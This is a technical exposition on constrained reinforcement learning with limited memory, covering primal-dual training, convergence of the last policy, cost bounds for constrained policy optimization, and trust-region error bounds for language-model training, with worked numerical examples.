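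The operator also needs reliable estimates of each saved policy's reward and cost. The operator can then find the best probabilities w_i by solving a small linear program, but any error in the estimated costs carries over to the mixture. Testing a single drawn policy doesn't measure the mixture's average cost, since in the example it would give either 0 or 2 when the average is 1. With several limits, every saved policy may break one of them even though the mixture meets them all.

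Designers who want to avoid mixtures can try to train a single final policy. Lu and colleagues do this for observable states by adding a bonus for randomness to the Lagrangian. However, better convergence cannot close a gap caused by the policy class.

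## Training with a multiplier on limited memory

Strong duality guarantees that a correct multiplier exists, but training still has to find it, along with a policy that meets the limit. An agent with a short memory must do this using predictions of reward and cost that omit what it has forgotten. Zaccaria and colleagues analyse this problem for window policies. Their theorem bounds the reward loss and the constraint violation together, but the bounds are small only when the window is long and training runs for very many updates.

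### The primal–dual loop

Zaccaria and colleagues start with a policy that chooses every action equally often and a multiplier of zero. Each round k has three steps:

1. Run the current policy π_k. Estimate its expected cost return V_c(π_k) and, for each window w and action a, the expected future total Q_k(w, a) of r − λ_k c.
2. Multiply the probability of each action by exp(η₁ Q_k(w, a)), then rescale the probabilities for each window so that they sum to 1.
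3. Set λ_{k+1} to λ_k + η₂(V_c(π_k) − d′), but keep it between 0 and λ_max.

The step sizes η₁ and η₂ control how fast the policy and the multiplier change. If η₁ is 0.05 and one action's Q-value is 2 higher than another's, the odds between them shift by a factor of e^0.1, or about 10%. The training limit d′ can be stricter than the real limit d.

The cap λ_max = 2/((1 − γ)ξ′), where ξ′ is the Slater margin under the training limit, is at least twice the optimal multiplier. At the optimal multiplier, a policy can break the limit without lowering the Lagrangian, because the extra reward offsets the penalty. At twice that multiplier, every violation lowers the Lagrangian, so a bound on the loss also bounds the violation.

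### A constrained problem whose states are windows

A window of length l holds the last l actions and the last l + 1 observations. Zaccaria and colleagues build a CMDP from windows by assigning each window a belief about the hidden state. They compute this belief with Bayes' rule from the distribution of starting states, as if the episode had begun where the window begins. The belief determines the window's expected reward and cost and the probabilities of the next observation, just as the exact belief does for a full history.

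The window's belief ignores everything older, so the error depends on how fast old information stops mattering. The filter-stability assumption is that some κ between 0 and 1 satisfies

TV(b_{h,a,o}, b_{h′,a,o}) ≤ (1 − κ) TV(b_h, b_{h′})

for all histories h and h′, actions a and observations o. Here TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. After l steps, the window's belief is therefore within (1 − κ)^l of the exact one.

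With rewards and costs between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's expected cost builds up as follows. The predicted cost of a single step is wrong by at most 2(1 − κ)^l. The probabilities of the next observation are wrong by at most 2(1 − κ)^l in total, and each observation leads to a future cost of at most 1/(1 − γ). Together these errors add at most 2(1 − κ)^l/(1 − γ) per step. Summing over discounted steps divides by 1 − γ once more:

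δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)^l / (1 − γ)²

The same bound holds for reward. Conversely, for every full-history policy, there is a window policy whose reward and cost in the window model are within δ(l) of the full-history policy's real reward and cost.

At γ = 0.9 and κ = 0.5, δ(l) is 200 × 0.5^l, which first falls below 0.1 at l = 11. The grid robot has five observations and four actions, so there are 5¹² × 4¹¹, or about 10¹⁵, windows of that length. Storing four four-byte action probabilities for each window would take about 16 petabytes. The factor of 2 in δ(l) is unnecessary, since an expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1 changes by at most the total variation distance. Removing it shortens the window by one step, but there are still about 5 × 10¹³ windows.

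### Tightening the limit

A window policy that meets a cost limit d in the window model can still exceed it in the real process. Zaccaria and colleagues therefore consider training with a tighter limit, d′ = d − δ(l). Any policy that meets d′ in the window model has a real expected cost of at most d.

The tightened problem must still have a solution. Suppose some history-dependent policy has a real cost ξ below d. Its counterpart in the window model may cost δ(l) more, and the limit is now δ(l) lower, so the remaining margin is ξ′ = ξ − 2δ(l). The method therefore needs ξ > 2δ(l). The best reward in the window model can then fall short of the best real reward by at most

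δ(l) + 2δ(l) / ((1 − γ)(ξ − 2δ(l)))

Dividing by the margin can turn a small model error into a large bound on lost reward. With γ = 0.9, κ = 0.5 and a real margin of 0.475, l = 11 gives a model error of 0.098, but the bound on lost reward is about 7.1 out of a possible 10. At l = 15 the bound falls to 0.27, but the number of windows rises to about 1.6 × 10²⁰.

### When old observations keep mattering

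Filter stability fails if one early observation matters for the whole episode. In the corridor with the perfect sensor, suppose the robot takes 12 steps from the door to the fork, with no decisions to make on the way. A warning at the door makes the probability of people 1, and a clear reading makes it 0. Identical readings later leave these two beliefs equally far apart, so no positive κ works. At the fork, a window with l = 11 no longer includes the door reading, but a robot that stored that reading as a single bit would lose nothing.

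The condition can fail even when evidence keeps arriving. In the corridor with the noisy sensor, one clear reading puts the probability of people at 0.06, while a warning followed by a clear reading puts it at 0.2. If both robots wait and read a warning, their beliefs become 0.2 and 0.5, so the distance between them grows from 0.14 to 0.30. With many more readings both beliefs would approach the truth, but the condition requires every step to bring them closer together. Zaccaria and colleagues note that their results extend to a weaker condition over several steps.

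One cited method for verifying the assumption works when the state's transitions are random enough relative to the information in the observations. Facts that stay fixed for an episode, such as a damaged wheel or a user's instruction, have no such randomness.

The assumption also fails in the grid used to test the algorithm. The robot always starts in the same cell, six moves from the goal, so the belief for a window with l = 4 gives the goal a probability of zero. After many "goal" readings in a row, however, the belief based on the full history gives the goal a probability of almost 1. A longer run of such readings brings the distance between the two beliefs as close to 1 as desired, which rules out every positive κ. The window beliefs would also predict zero reward. Since the trained policies learn to reach the goal, the experiments must have computed the window beliefs in some other way.

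### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose the assumptions hold and e bounds the average error of the estimates in step 1. With suitable step sizes, the average expected cost of the K policies exceeds d by at most

[d′ − d + δ(l)]₊ + 2(ξ′ + 1)e + (((1 − γ)ξ′ + 2)/(1 − γ)²) √(2 ln|A| / K) + 2(1 + (1 − γ)d′) / ((1 − γ)√K)

where [x]₊ is x if positive and 0 otherwise, and |A| is the number of actions. The first term comes from the short memory and vanishes at the tightened limit. The second comes from estimation, and the last two from stopping after K updates. The bound on the average reward loss has the same three sources, but most of its terms also contain a factor of 1/((1 − γ)ξ′).

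The proof relies on the fact that, in each window, the exponential update does nearly as well over K rounds as the best fixed action, even though λ keeps changing the scores. This rules out persistent violations, because they would push λ up and make the Lagrangian loss too large for that to hold.

For the grid with l = 3 and no tightening, the margin in the window model is 0.475. After 10,000 updates, the last two terms of the violation bound add to 3.6, about five times the limit of 0.692. Their sum falls below 0.1 only after about 13 million updates. The corresponding terms for reward take about 5.5 billion updates. These figures assume perfect estimates and leave out the error from short memory.

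With real data, e does not shrink to zero either. Zaccaria and colleagues analyse temporal-difference learning, which updates each estimate using the observed reward or cost plus the estimate for the next step. Some error remains however much data the agent collects, because the data come from the real process while the estimates are meant for the window model. Halving the rest of the error takes roughly 16 times as many samples. The result also assumes that the agent keeps visiting every relevant window and action. The exponential update does not ensure this, because it can drive an action's probability close to zero.

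### Results on the seven-by-seven grid

The main experiments used exact values from the window model, so they had no estimation error. Zaccaria and colleagues did not tighten the limit of 0.692, because κ is not available to the method. The table gives averages over all policies from 10,000 updates, measured in the real process.

| l | Windows of full length | Average reward | Average cost | Average cost when trained without a constraint |
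|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.60 | 1.37 | 1.85 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.89 | 1.23 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 2.75 | 1.02 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 3.18 | 0.99 | 2.20 |
| 4 | 800,000 | 3.33 | 0.93 | 1.61 |

Longer windows raised reward and lowered cost, as the theory predicts, but even at l = 4 the average cost was 34% above the limit. Zaccaria and colleagues compared these results with those of a planner that knows the model and tracks the exact belief. Its solution earned a reward of 3.43 at a cost of 0.68, so the four-step windows had a higher cost and earned less reward. A robot that can see which cell it is in can earn 4.16 within the same limit.

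Zaccaria and colleagues measured the averages by drawing one of the 10,000 policies at random for each episode. The earliest policies therefore count as much as the latest, so some of the excess cost comes from the start of training. The theorem covers this mixture of policies, and the averages don't show how the last policy behaves.

With stricter training limits, down to 0.336, both the real cost and the reward fell for l = 3. This suggests that a practical substitute for δ(l) is to lower the training limit until the measured cost is acceptable. At κ = 0.5, the formula would give a reduction of 25, which is impossible with a limit of 0.692.

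The theorem's step size for the policy proved too small. For 1,000 updates, the theorem prescribes an η₁ of at most 0.00014, while the main experiments used 0.053. It also prescribes a much larger η₂ than the experiments used. With the theorem's step sizes, violations fell further but reward improved much more slowly. Replacing the exact values with temporal-difference estimates generally made both reward and cost less accurate.

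### Why the last policy can be far from the average

The two-action problem shows how individual policies can be bad even when their average is good. The probability p of the risky action may be at most 0.3. The update raises p while the multiplier λ is below 1 and lowers it while λ is above 1. The multiplier rises while p is above 0.3 and falls while p is below it.

Suppose p has just climbed to the limit of 0.3 and λ is still low. The policy keeps moving towards the risky action while λ starts to rise. By the time λ reaches 1, p is far above 0.3, so λ keeps rising and pushes p down past the limit. With equal and very small step sizes, starting from p = 0.5 and λ = 0, this cycle repeats indefinitely, with p moving between about 0.03 and 0.77 and λ between 0 and 2. The average of p is exactly 0.3, but a run that stops near the peak of p produces a policy with more than twice the permitted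 cost.

More training does not help because the cycle does not shrink, and smaller steps only slow it down. An operator who does not want to deploy a mixture of saved policies has to change the algorithm.

### Damping the cycle

*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives two algorithms whose latest policy converges to an optimal one. Both convergence results assume that the policy sees a Markov state.

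The first algorithm adds a small bonus τ for randomness to the policy's objective and a penalty on large multipliers. Both pull the process towards the centre of the cycle, so the swings die out. In the two-action problem with τ = 0.01, it settles at p = 0.310 and λ = 1.008. The bonus and penalty shift this point slightly, which here leaves a permanent violation of 0.01. Training with a limit of 0.28 gives p = 0.290, which satisfies the original limit. Ding and colleagues show in general that a slightly stricter limit can eliminate the final policy's violation.

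This method is slow. Ding and colleagues bring both the reward loss and the violation below ε by choosing τ on the order of ε² and a step size on the order of ε⁴. The number of updates grows like 1/ε⁶, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about 64 times as many updates, compared with 4 times for the guarantee on the average.

The second algorithm, an optimistic method, keeps two copies of the policy and the multiplier. It reuses the latest gradient to predict the result of the next update, then takes the actual step using the gradient at the predicted point. The policy is therefore updated using the multiplier's predicted value, which counteracts the delay that causes the cycle. Each update shrinks the distance to the optimum by a constant factor.

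That faster rate requires every state to have a positive probability of being the starting state. Windows violate this assumption, because an episode begins with a single observation and cannot start in a longer window. Starting episodes evenly across all windows would not make the rate useful in practice, because the proven speed contains the cube of the smallest starting probability, which for the grid with l = 4 is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸.

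The slower, regularised method carries over to windows if the values are exact. The window model is an ordinary CMDP with finitely many states, so the final policy's cost in that model exceeds the training limit by at most ε. If that limit is d − δ(l) − ε and some window policy meets it with a margin, the final policy's real cost is at most d. This guarantee combines the two papers' results, and neither paper states it. The proof fails when the values come from samples of the real process, because windows are not Markov states of that process.

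Ding and colleagues compared their two algorithms with two others in a small simulated problem. A standard primal–dual algorithm oscillated and ended with a policy that violated the constraint. Both new algorithms ended with policies that satisfied it, and the optimistic one achieved the most reward. An algorithm that smooths the multiplier with a feedback controller hardly oscillated but achieved far less reward.

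### Letting the multiplier run after deployment

Another remedy is to keep updating the multiplier after training ends. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an agent that must monitor two regions. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each region and should otherwise stay at a base, which it has to pass through to get from one region to the other.

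No fixed multipliers make an agent do this. Let time at the base have value 1 and time in the two regions have values λ₁ and λ₂. If λ₁ is larger than λ₂, the best policy never visits the second region. If they are equal and below 1, the agent returns to the base after every visit and spends only half its time in the two regions combined. If they are equal and above 1, it enters one region and stays there. If both are exactly 1, every policy scores the same, so training does not favor one that meets the requirements.

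Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train a policy that receives λ as an additional input and maximises the Lagrangian for any λ it receives. During operation, the agent measures how much time it spends in each region and adjusts the multipliers after every fixed number of steps. The multiplier of a neglected region rises until the agent goes there. Stated for costs, the update is

λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + η(c̄_k − d))

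where c̄_k is the average cost during period k and d now limits the long-run average cost per step.

The theorem assumes that some policy meets all the constraints with a margin, that rewards are bounded and that measurements are unbiased. The running system then satisfies the long-run constraints with probability 1. Its average reward is at most ηB²/2 below the optimum, where B bounds the difference between the measured quantity and its required level at any step. These guarantees apply only while the multiplier λ keeps updating, so a policy obtained by freezing λ is not guaranteed to be close to optimal.

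The constraint can take a long time to hold. If λ starts at 0, summing the updates shows that the average excess cost over K periods is at most λ_K/(ηK). With λ_K = 2 and η = 0.01, the average excess over 1,000 periods can still be 0.2. A larger η corrects violations sooner but loosens the bound on lost reward.

This policy needs memory at deployment even if it sees the full state, because λ summarises past costs. The system must also measure those costs while it operates. If software resets λ to 0 at the start of every short episode, the agent begins each one with the policy that ignores cost. If λ carries over between episodes, high costs in one user's session make the agent more cautious with the next user. The theorem assumes a Markov state, so an agent that doesn't see the full state needs a memory of its observations as well as λ.

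### Recurrent networks

Windows discard old observations at a fixed age, while a recurrent network can keep them for as long as they matter. Cayci and Eryilmaz (2024), in *Recurrent Natural Policy Gradient for POMDPs*, prove a training guarantee for such networks, without a constraint. Their network updates its memory vector by

H_t = ϱ(W H_{t−1} + U x_t)

where x_t contains an observation and an action, and ϱ is a smooth function applied to each entry. W is diagonal, so each unit feeds back only into itself. One network of this kind chooses actions, and another estimates the expected future reward after each history. The policy update is a natural gradient step, which measures the size of a change by its effect on the action probabilities.

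The theorem bounds the reward loss of the best policy produced during training. Apart from the errors in estimating and representing future reward, the bound shrinks as the number of updates and the width of the network grow. The theorem assumes that the weights stay close to their random starting values and that networks of this kind can represent the expected future reward of every policy produced during training.

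How wide the network must be depends on the length of its memory. Let q be the product of the largest recurrent weight and the steepest slope of ϱ. The network size and the number of updates grow with

1 + q + q² + … + q^(T−1)

where T is the number of steps that training considers. At γ = 0.9 and with rewards of at most 1, the error from ignoring later steps falls below 0.1 at T = 73. For q = 0.9, the sum never exceeds 10. For q = 1.1, it is about 10,500 at T = 73, and it keeps growing geometrically. The guarantee is therefore useful for short memories and becomes very demanding for long ones, which are the main reason to prefer a recurrent network to a window.

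The bound also contains the largest ratio between the probabilities that the optimal policy and a training policy give to the same sequence of events. If an optimal deterministic policy chooses among four actions and the first training policy chooses at random, this ratio can reach 4⁷³, or about 10⁴⁴. Estimation errors would have to be extremely small to compensate.

A guarantee for the best policy is not enough under a constraint. In the two-action problem, the policy with the highest reward always takes the risky action, and the policy with the lowest cost never takes it. A run that produced only these two policies would include the best one for each measure but none that is good on both. A guarantee for the constrained problem would need to bound average reward and average cost over the same policies while λ changes. Cayci and Eryilmaz do not prove such a bound, and they leave attention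 and the gated recurrent networks common in practice to future work.

The training method Khan and Subramanian propose in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* does include a constraint. It updates the recurrent memory fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest, so the faster components should nearly settle before the slower ones change much. Step sizes of i^(−0.6), i^(−0.8) and 1/i, respectively, at update i meet the formal requirements. At update 10,000, the memory's step size is then about 40 times the multiplier's.

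The paper has no convergence theorem for the neural networks in this loop, and it notes that practical implementations rarely satisfy the step-size conditions. Ding and colleagues add that methods that update at separate speeds are sensitive to their settings and hard to tune.

The printed multiplier update mistakenly adds only the positive part of the measured excess cost to the multiplier λ, so λ can rise but never fall. Even if a policy's true cost is under the limit, any batch of episodes whose measured cost happens to exceed the limit makes λ permanently larger, and the policy becomes more and more cautious. The correct update adds the full difference between the measured cost and the limit, positive or negative, then sets λ to 0 if the result is negative.

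## Bounding the cost increase from one policy update

Primal–dual training raises the multiplier only after the cost exceeds the limit, so some of the policies it produces violate the limit. Constrained policy optimization, the method of Achiam and colleagues, predicts a new policy's cost from the old policy's data and allows only updates small enough for the prediction to be reliable. The prediction error has a proven bound that holds on histories as well as on states, but the bound is so loose that it often exceeds any cost the policy could incur.

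### Predicting the new policy's cost

Let π be the old policy, π′ the new one, and A_c(s, a) the cost advantage under the old policy: the expected extra cost of taking action a in state s and then following π again. The performance-difference identity gives the exact change in expected cost:

V_c(π′) − V_c(π) = (1/(1−γ)) Σ_s μ′(s) g(s), with g(s) = Σ_a π′(a | s) A_c(s, a)

Here μ′(s) is the discounted frequency with which the new policy visits s. The proof is a telescoping sum. The average advantage at step t equals the average of c_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), where V is the old policy's expected future cost. When we weight each step by γ^t and add them up, every V cancels except the one for the starting state, which leaves the new policy's cost minus the old policy's.

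Measuring μ′ would require running the new policy. Constrained policy optimization uses the old policy's frequencies μ instead, which gives a prediction called the surrogate:

S(π′) = (1/(1−γ)) Σ_s μ(s) g(s)

The surrogate evaluates each changed action as if the old policy made all the other choices. Suppose a robot passes two forks and incurs a cost of 1 only if it turns left at both, with no discounting. The old policy turns left with probability 0.1 at each fork, so its expected cost is 0.01. If the new policy turns left with probability 0.2 at each fork, its expected cost is 0.04. The surrogate predicts 0.03 because it adds the effects of changing the probability at each fork separately. It omits the additional effect of changing both, which is the square of the change in probability, or 0.01.

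In general, the surrogate's error is at most ε/(1−γ) times the sum of |μ′(s) − μ(s)|, where ε is the largest absolute value of g(s) in any state. To bound that sum, imagine running both policies side by side with shared random numbers. In state s they choose different actions with probability TV(s), the total variation distance between their action probabilities. Once they differ, all later states can differ too, and those states carry γ/(1−γ) times the weight of the current step. This gives

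Σ_s |μ′(s) − μ(s)| ≤ (2γ/(1−γ)) Σ_s μ(s) TV(s)

Training usually measures the size of an update by KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality says that TV is at most √(KL/2), so an average KL divergence of at most δ keeps the average TV below √(δ/2). Constrained policy optimization maximises predicted reward subject to this trust region and to V_c(π) + S(π′) ≤ d. The new policy's cost then satisfies

V_c(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1−γ)²

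If the estimates are exact and each update solves its optimization problem, the excess cost does not build up over training, because every update starts from the current policy's actual cost.

### The size of the excess

For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the excess is 1,400ε. Suppose the update changes the action probabilities by a TV of 0.07 in every state, which the trust region permits, and some action leads to one unit more future cost than another. Then ε can be 0.07 and the excess 99, while no policy can have a cost return above 100 if costs are between 0 and 1. Under these assumptions the excess is about 9,900δ, so keeping it below 1 requires δ to be about 0.0001. At the grid robot's γ of 0.9, the same calculation with δ = 0.01 gives an excess of 0.9, which is above the robot's limit of 0.692. All these figures apply to agents that see the state.

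Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would keep every policy within the limit if the starting policy meets it. The update adds to the predicted cost a penalty proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, which makes the prediction an upper bound. They do not use this update because the penalty is large when γ is close to 1, and the resulting steps could be very small.

The implemented algorithm makes further approximations. It treats reward and cost as linear in the network's weights and the KL divergence as quadratic, then shortens the step until the sampled estimates meet the constraints. If the approximate problem has no solution, it takes a step aimed only at reducing cost. The theorem assumes an exact solution, so it does not strictly cover these updates.

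In experiments with constrained policy optimization, cost exceeded the limit by far less than the theory allows. The tasks required simulated robots to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or to collect apples while avoiding bombs. Cost rose almost directly to the limit and stayed near it, whereas a primal–dual method often overshot or undershot. Constrained policy optimization computes its multiplier afresh at each update, which avoids the lag of adjusting a stored multiplier. Adding the predicted risk of entering an unsafe state to the cost compensated for almost all of the remaining error. Fixed penalties were much less reliable. On one task, a penalty of 1 led to very high costs, while a penalty of 5 produced agents that never learned to earn reward.

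### Histories in place of states

The derivation requires a Markov state, a policy that acts on it, and bounded costs, and the history-state CMDP has all three. Achiam and colleagues prove the bound for finitely many states, but the same sums converge for countably many histories because γ is below 1. The bound therefore holds for window, recurrent and transformer policies, with h in place of s.

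The operator can estimate the average divergence from sampled episodes, because the average is over histories that the old policy produces. At each sampled history, the operator compares the two policies' action probabilities. The quantity ε is harder to estimate, because it is a maximum over all histories, including those the old policy never reaches. If the old policy never turns left, its episodes include no data on the second fork after a left turn, which is where a change of policy would matter most. A designer who knows nothing about such histories can only use the largest possible value, 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, that gives an excess of 140,000.

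A cruder bound avoids ε. It is an inference from the side-by-side argument and does not appear in the paper. For costs between 0 and 1,

V_c(π′) ≤ V_c(π) + (average TV) / (1−γ)²

The probability that the two runs have diverged by a given step is at most the sum of the expected TVs up to that step, and a diverged run adds at most 1 to the cost of each step. Sampling can estimate every term in the resulting bound, but the bound shrinks only in proportion to the TV, while the surrogate's true error shrinks with the square of the TV. At γ = 0.99, the bound limits the increase to 1 only if the average TV is at most 0.0001. Guaranteeing that through Pinsker's inequality would require a KL divergence of at most 2 × 10⁻⁸.

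How the divergence is averaged also matters. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues point out that trust region policy optimization, the unconstrained forerunner of this method, divides the total KL divergence by the number of time steps. The policy may then change by the same average amount per step however long the episode lasts. But the divergence between whole episodes is a sum over steps, so the same small change per step adds up to more over a longer episode. A trust region based on whole episodes therefore allows less change per step as a robot learns to survive longer.

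In *Bayes-Adaptive Deep Model-Based Policy Optimisation*, Hoang and Ngo (2020) apply trust-region training to recurrent policies for robots with uncertain dynamics. They write the probability ratio, the advantage and the average KL divergence in terms of histories, as the theory requires. Their method has no cost limit.

### Stored memory vectors go out of date

Training software often saves a recurrent policy's memory vector at each step while the agent collects data. But an update changes the weights that produce the vector, so the new policy would have a different vector after the same history. Feeding the saved vector into the updated network therefore gives the wrong action probabilities for the new policy.

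Suppose a robot with a recurrent policy stores a warning as a number, z = 1, and later enters a corridor with log-odds of 2 − 4z, which gives a probability of 0.12. An update then halves the weight that writes the warning to memory, so z falls to 0.5 and the probability of entering rises to 0.5. Software that reuses the z saved before the update computes a probability ratio of exactly 1 and a KL divergence of 0. The correct ratio is 4.2, and the correct KL divergence at this history is 0.43, which is 43 times a KL limit δ of 0.01.

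This problem arises from how recurrent networks work, and replaying each episode's observations and actions through the updated network fixes it. Starting the replay partway through an episode from a saved vector leaves some of the error. A transformer avoids the problem if it rereads the history with its new weights instead of reusing internal values cached before the update.

### An advantage over three consecutive observations

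Policies without memory have a different problem. Suppose the two forks look identical to a robot with no memory, and its old policy never turns left. If the designer defines the advantage in terms of observations, turning left at a fork adds no cost, because the old policy never makes the other left turn. The advantage is therefore zero everywhere, and so is ε. The formulas predict no cost for any new policy, including one that always turns left and has a cost of 1.

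The identity fails because the meaning of the observation depends on the policy. Once the robot starts turning left at the first fork, the second fork becomes dangerous, although it looks the same. The bound still holds if the advantage and ε refer to full histories, even though the policy ignores the history. An operator can still estimate the surrogate from data by multiplying each recorded future cost by the ratio of the new policy's probability of the recorded action to the old policy's. Estimating ε is harder because the observations alone do not determine it.

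Azizzadenesheli and colleagues propose an advantage that spans three consecutive observations and the actions between them:

A = Q(o_{t+1}, a_t, o_t) − V(o_t, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1})

V is the old policy's expected future return given the current observation, the previous observation and the previous action. Q is the expected return from step t given the current observation, the current action and the next observation. V at step t+1 depends on the same three items as Q at step t, so the sum telescopes again and the identity is exact.

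Their proof concerns rewards that depend on the observation and action, but it also applies to costs of the same kind. If the cost depends on the hidden state, as the grid robot's does, the observations must include the cost. In the two-fork example, a sensor that reports damage after the second fork is enough. The identity then gives the correct increase of 0.03 when the probability of turning left rises from 0.1 to 0.2.

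The surrogate predicts less accurately when the state is hidden. Changing an action would change the next observation, but the data contain only the observation that followed the old action. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues' bound on policy improvement includes an extra term, the advantage gap, which is zero if the agent sees the state. If the agent doesn't see the state, a small trust region alone may therefore not make the prediction accurate.

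### Token sequences without discounting

For a language model, the state is the prefix, and training usually scores the finished response without discounting (γ = 1). The bounds above divide by (1−γ)², so they become infinite in this case. Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026), in *Fibration Policy Optimization*, prove the corresponding result for the trust region. Its maximum radius in the classical theory is (1−γ)/(8γ), which is 0.0013 at γ = 0.99 and 0 at γ = 1, where the policy cannot change at all. The theorem rules out this formula for the radius but does not rule out other trust regions, because errors in a response of limited length can accumulate over only a limited number of steps.

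Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive a version for responses of at most T tokens. Let ρ_t be the new policy's probability for the recorded token t divided by the old policy's. The surrogate for the change in expected reward is

L(π′) = E[ r(x, y) Σ_t (ρ_t − 1) ]

where the expectation covers responses from the old policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and D is the largest TV at any prefix, the surrogate differs from the true change by at most

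2T(T−1)D²

The two forks correspond to T = 2 and D = 0.1, so the bound is 0.04, compared with an actual error of 0.01. Because the bound grows with T², it becomes too loose to be useful for long responses. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at any prefix. The bound is 1,677, although the reward cannot exceed 1.

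### Tighter bounds for long responses

In the classical proof, each token contributes at most 4D times the shift in the distribution of prefixes before it. The proof allows this shift to grow by D with every token, without limit. Li, Liu and colleagues obtain smaller bounds by limiting the shift in other ways. Their worked example has 4,096 tokens, a maximum KL divergence of 0.0001 per token, and a KL divergence of 0.01 between the distributions of whole responses. The last column also uses measured total variation distances of 0.005 for the worst token and 0.05 for whole responses.

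| Limit on the shift before token t | Growth with T | Error bound from KL | Error bound with measured TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by D per token | T² | 1,677 | 839 |
| Grows by D per token, but never exceeds 1 | T, once the cap applies | 113.8 | 79.9 |
| Pinsker's inequality applied to whole prefixes | T^1.5 | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| The shift for the whole response, used at every token | T | 8.2 | 4.1 |

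Pinsker's inequality helps because KL divergences add up along a sequence, while TV is at most the square root of half their sum. The bound on the shift in a 400-token prefix is therefore only 20 times the bound for a single token, instead of 400 times.

The last row also depends on the assumption that most tokens hardly change. If every token had the maximum divergence, the total for a response would be 0.41 instead of 0.01, and the best bound from KL would be 35.0. Another bound in the paper uses the average divergence at each position instead of the maximum. Its value depends on the data, but in this example it is at most 35.0 using KL and 24.7 using measured TV.

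Even 8.2 and 4.1 exceed the maximum reward of 1, although the paper describes its guarantee as non-vacuous. To certify an improvement, the surrogate would have to predict a gain of more than 4.1, but expected reward can change by at most 0.05 when the total variation distance between the old and new response distributions is 0.05.

### Whether average divergence is enough

Li, Liu and colleagues argue that controlling the average divergence is not enough and that the divergence at the worst token must be controlled. In their proof, a single prefix occurs with probability p and has a KL divergence of 1, and the policy is unchanged at every other prefix. As p approaches 0, the average divergence approaches 0 but the maximum remains 1. This proves that the average cannot bound the maximum, but not that it cannot bound the error in expected reward.

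Qi and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the surrogate's error is at most 4D̄, where D̄ is the expected sum of the TVs over all tokens of a response. In the example with the rare prefix, p = 0.001 gives an error of at most 0.003. The position-by-position bound of Li, Liu and colleagues is never larger than 4D̄, because it caps the later shift at 1.

This average bound is valid, but it can never show that an update improves the policy. Moving a given amount of probability between tokens changes the expected reward by at most that amount, so the surrogate gain is at most D̄. Subtracting an error of 4D̄ always leaves a negative number unless the policies are identical.

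The worst prefix still matters for safety, because a model can change little on average but completely at a rare prefix that some users reach. Sampling may also miss such a prefix. If it occurs with probability 0.001, there is a 37% chance that it appears in none of 1,000 test responses.

### Replacing reward with cost

These papers on language models bound changes in reward, and the bounds on cost below are inferences from their methods. Suppose each response has a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 if harmful and 0 if not. The error bounds hold whether the prediction is too high or too low, so they also apply to cost. If an update keeps the predicted cost at most d, the actual cost is at most d + B, where B is any of the error bounds above. With B = 4.1, this bound is useless because the cost can never exceed 1.

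A more direct argument gives a much better result. Changing the distribution of responses by some TV can raise the probability of any set of responses by at most that TV. Therefore

V_c(π′) ≤ V_c(π) + TV(whole responses) ≤ V_c(π) + D̄

Qi and colleagues use the second inequality as a lemma in their proof. The argument limits how much one update can worsen reward or cost. That is the guarantee needed for cost, but for reward, trust-region theory aims to prove improvement. In the worked example, the cost can rise by at most 0.05, so a model with a cost of 0.03 would have a cost of at most 0.08 after the update.

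The direct bound also holds when users or tools reply during the episode, whether or not the environment has a hidden state. Their response probabilities after a given history are the same under both policies, so only the model's own tokens contribute to D̄.

Keeping the increase small still requires very small updates. Limiting it to 0.01 through Pinsker's inequality requires a KL divergence of at most 0.0002 for the whole response, or about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per token over 4,096 tokens. Increases can also add up, so ten updates that each allow 0.05 could raise the cost by 0.5 unless the operator measures the cost again between updates.

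For rare harms, KL divergence gives a sharper bound than TV. Suppose the old model produces a harmful response with probability p, and the new one with probability q. The divergence between these two probabilities cannot exceed K, the KL divergence between the distributions of whole responses:

p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)) ≤ K

K is the average of log(π/π′) over responses from the old policy, so it can be estimated from that policy's samples. With p = 0.1% and K = 0.01, Pinsker's inequality allows q to reach 7.2%, while this formula limits it to about 1.35%, which is still more than 13 times the original rate.

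The relevant new policy is the one that users will receive. Li, Liu and colleagues explain that the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can compute different probabilities from identical weights. Models that route each token to a few specialised subnetworks are especially sensitive, because a tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks a token goes to. The token can then have a probability of 0.9 in one system and 0.001 in the other. A bound computed only in the training software omits this difference, so the operator would have to measure it and add it to the bound.

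### What training rules enforce

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm for language models, does not bound the divergences in these theorems. It removes the incentive to change a sampled token's probability further once the ratio ρ_t leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Qi and colleagues give two examples. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, which is far outside the range, although the probability changes by only about 0.01. Lowering another token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 changes it by 0.19, but the ratio of 0.808 stays within the range.

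Their alternative blocks an update that would move a token's probability further from the old policy once the estimated divergence at its prefix exceeds a threshold. Comparing the two policies' probabilities over the full vocabulary would take too much memory, so the method estimates the divergence from the sampled token alone or from that token and the most likely ones. Both estimates worked well for stabilising training, but they are lower bounds on the true divergence, and a safety certificate needs an upper bound.

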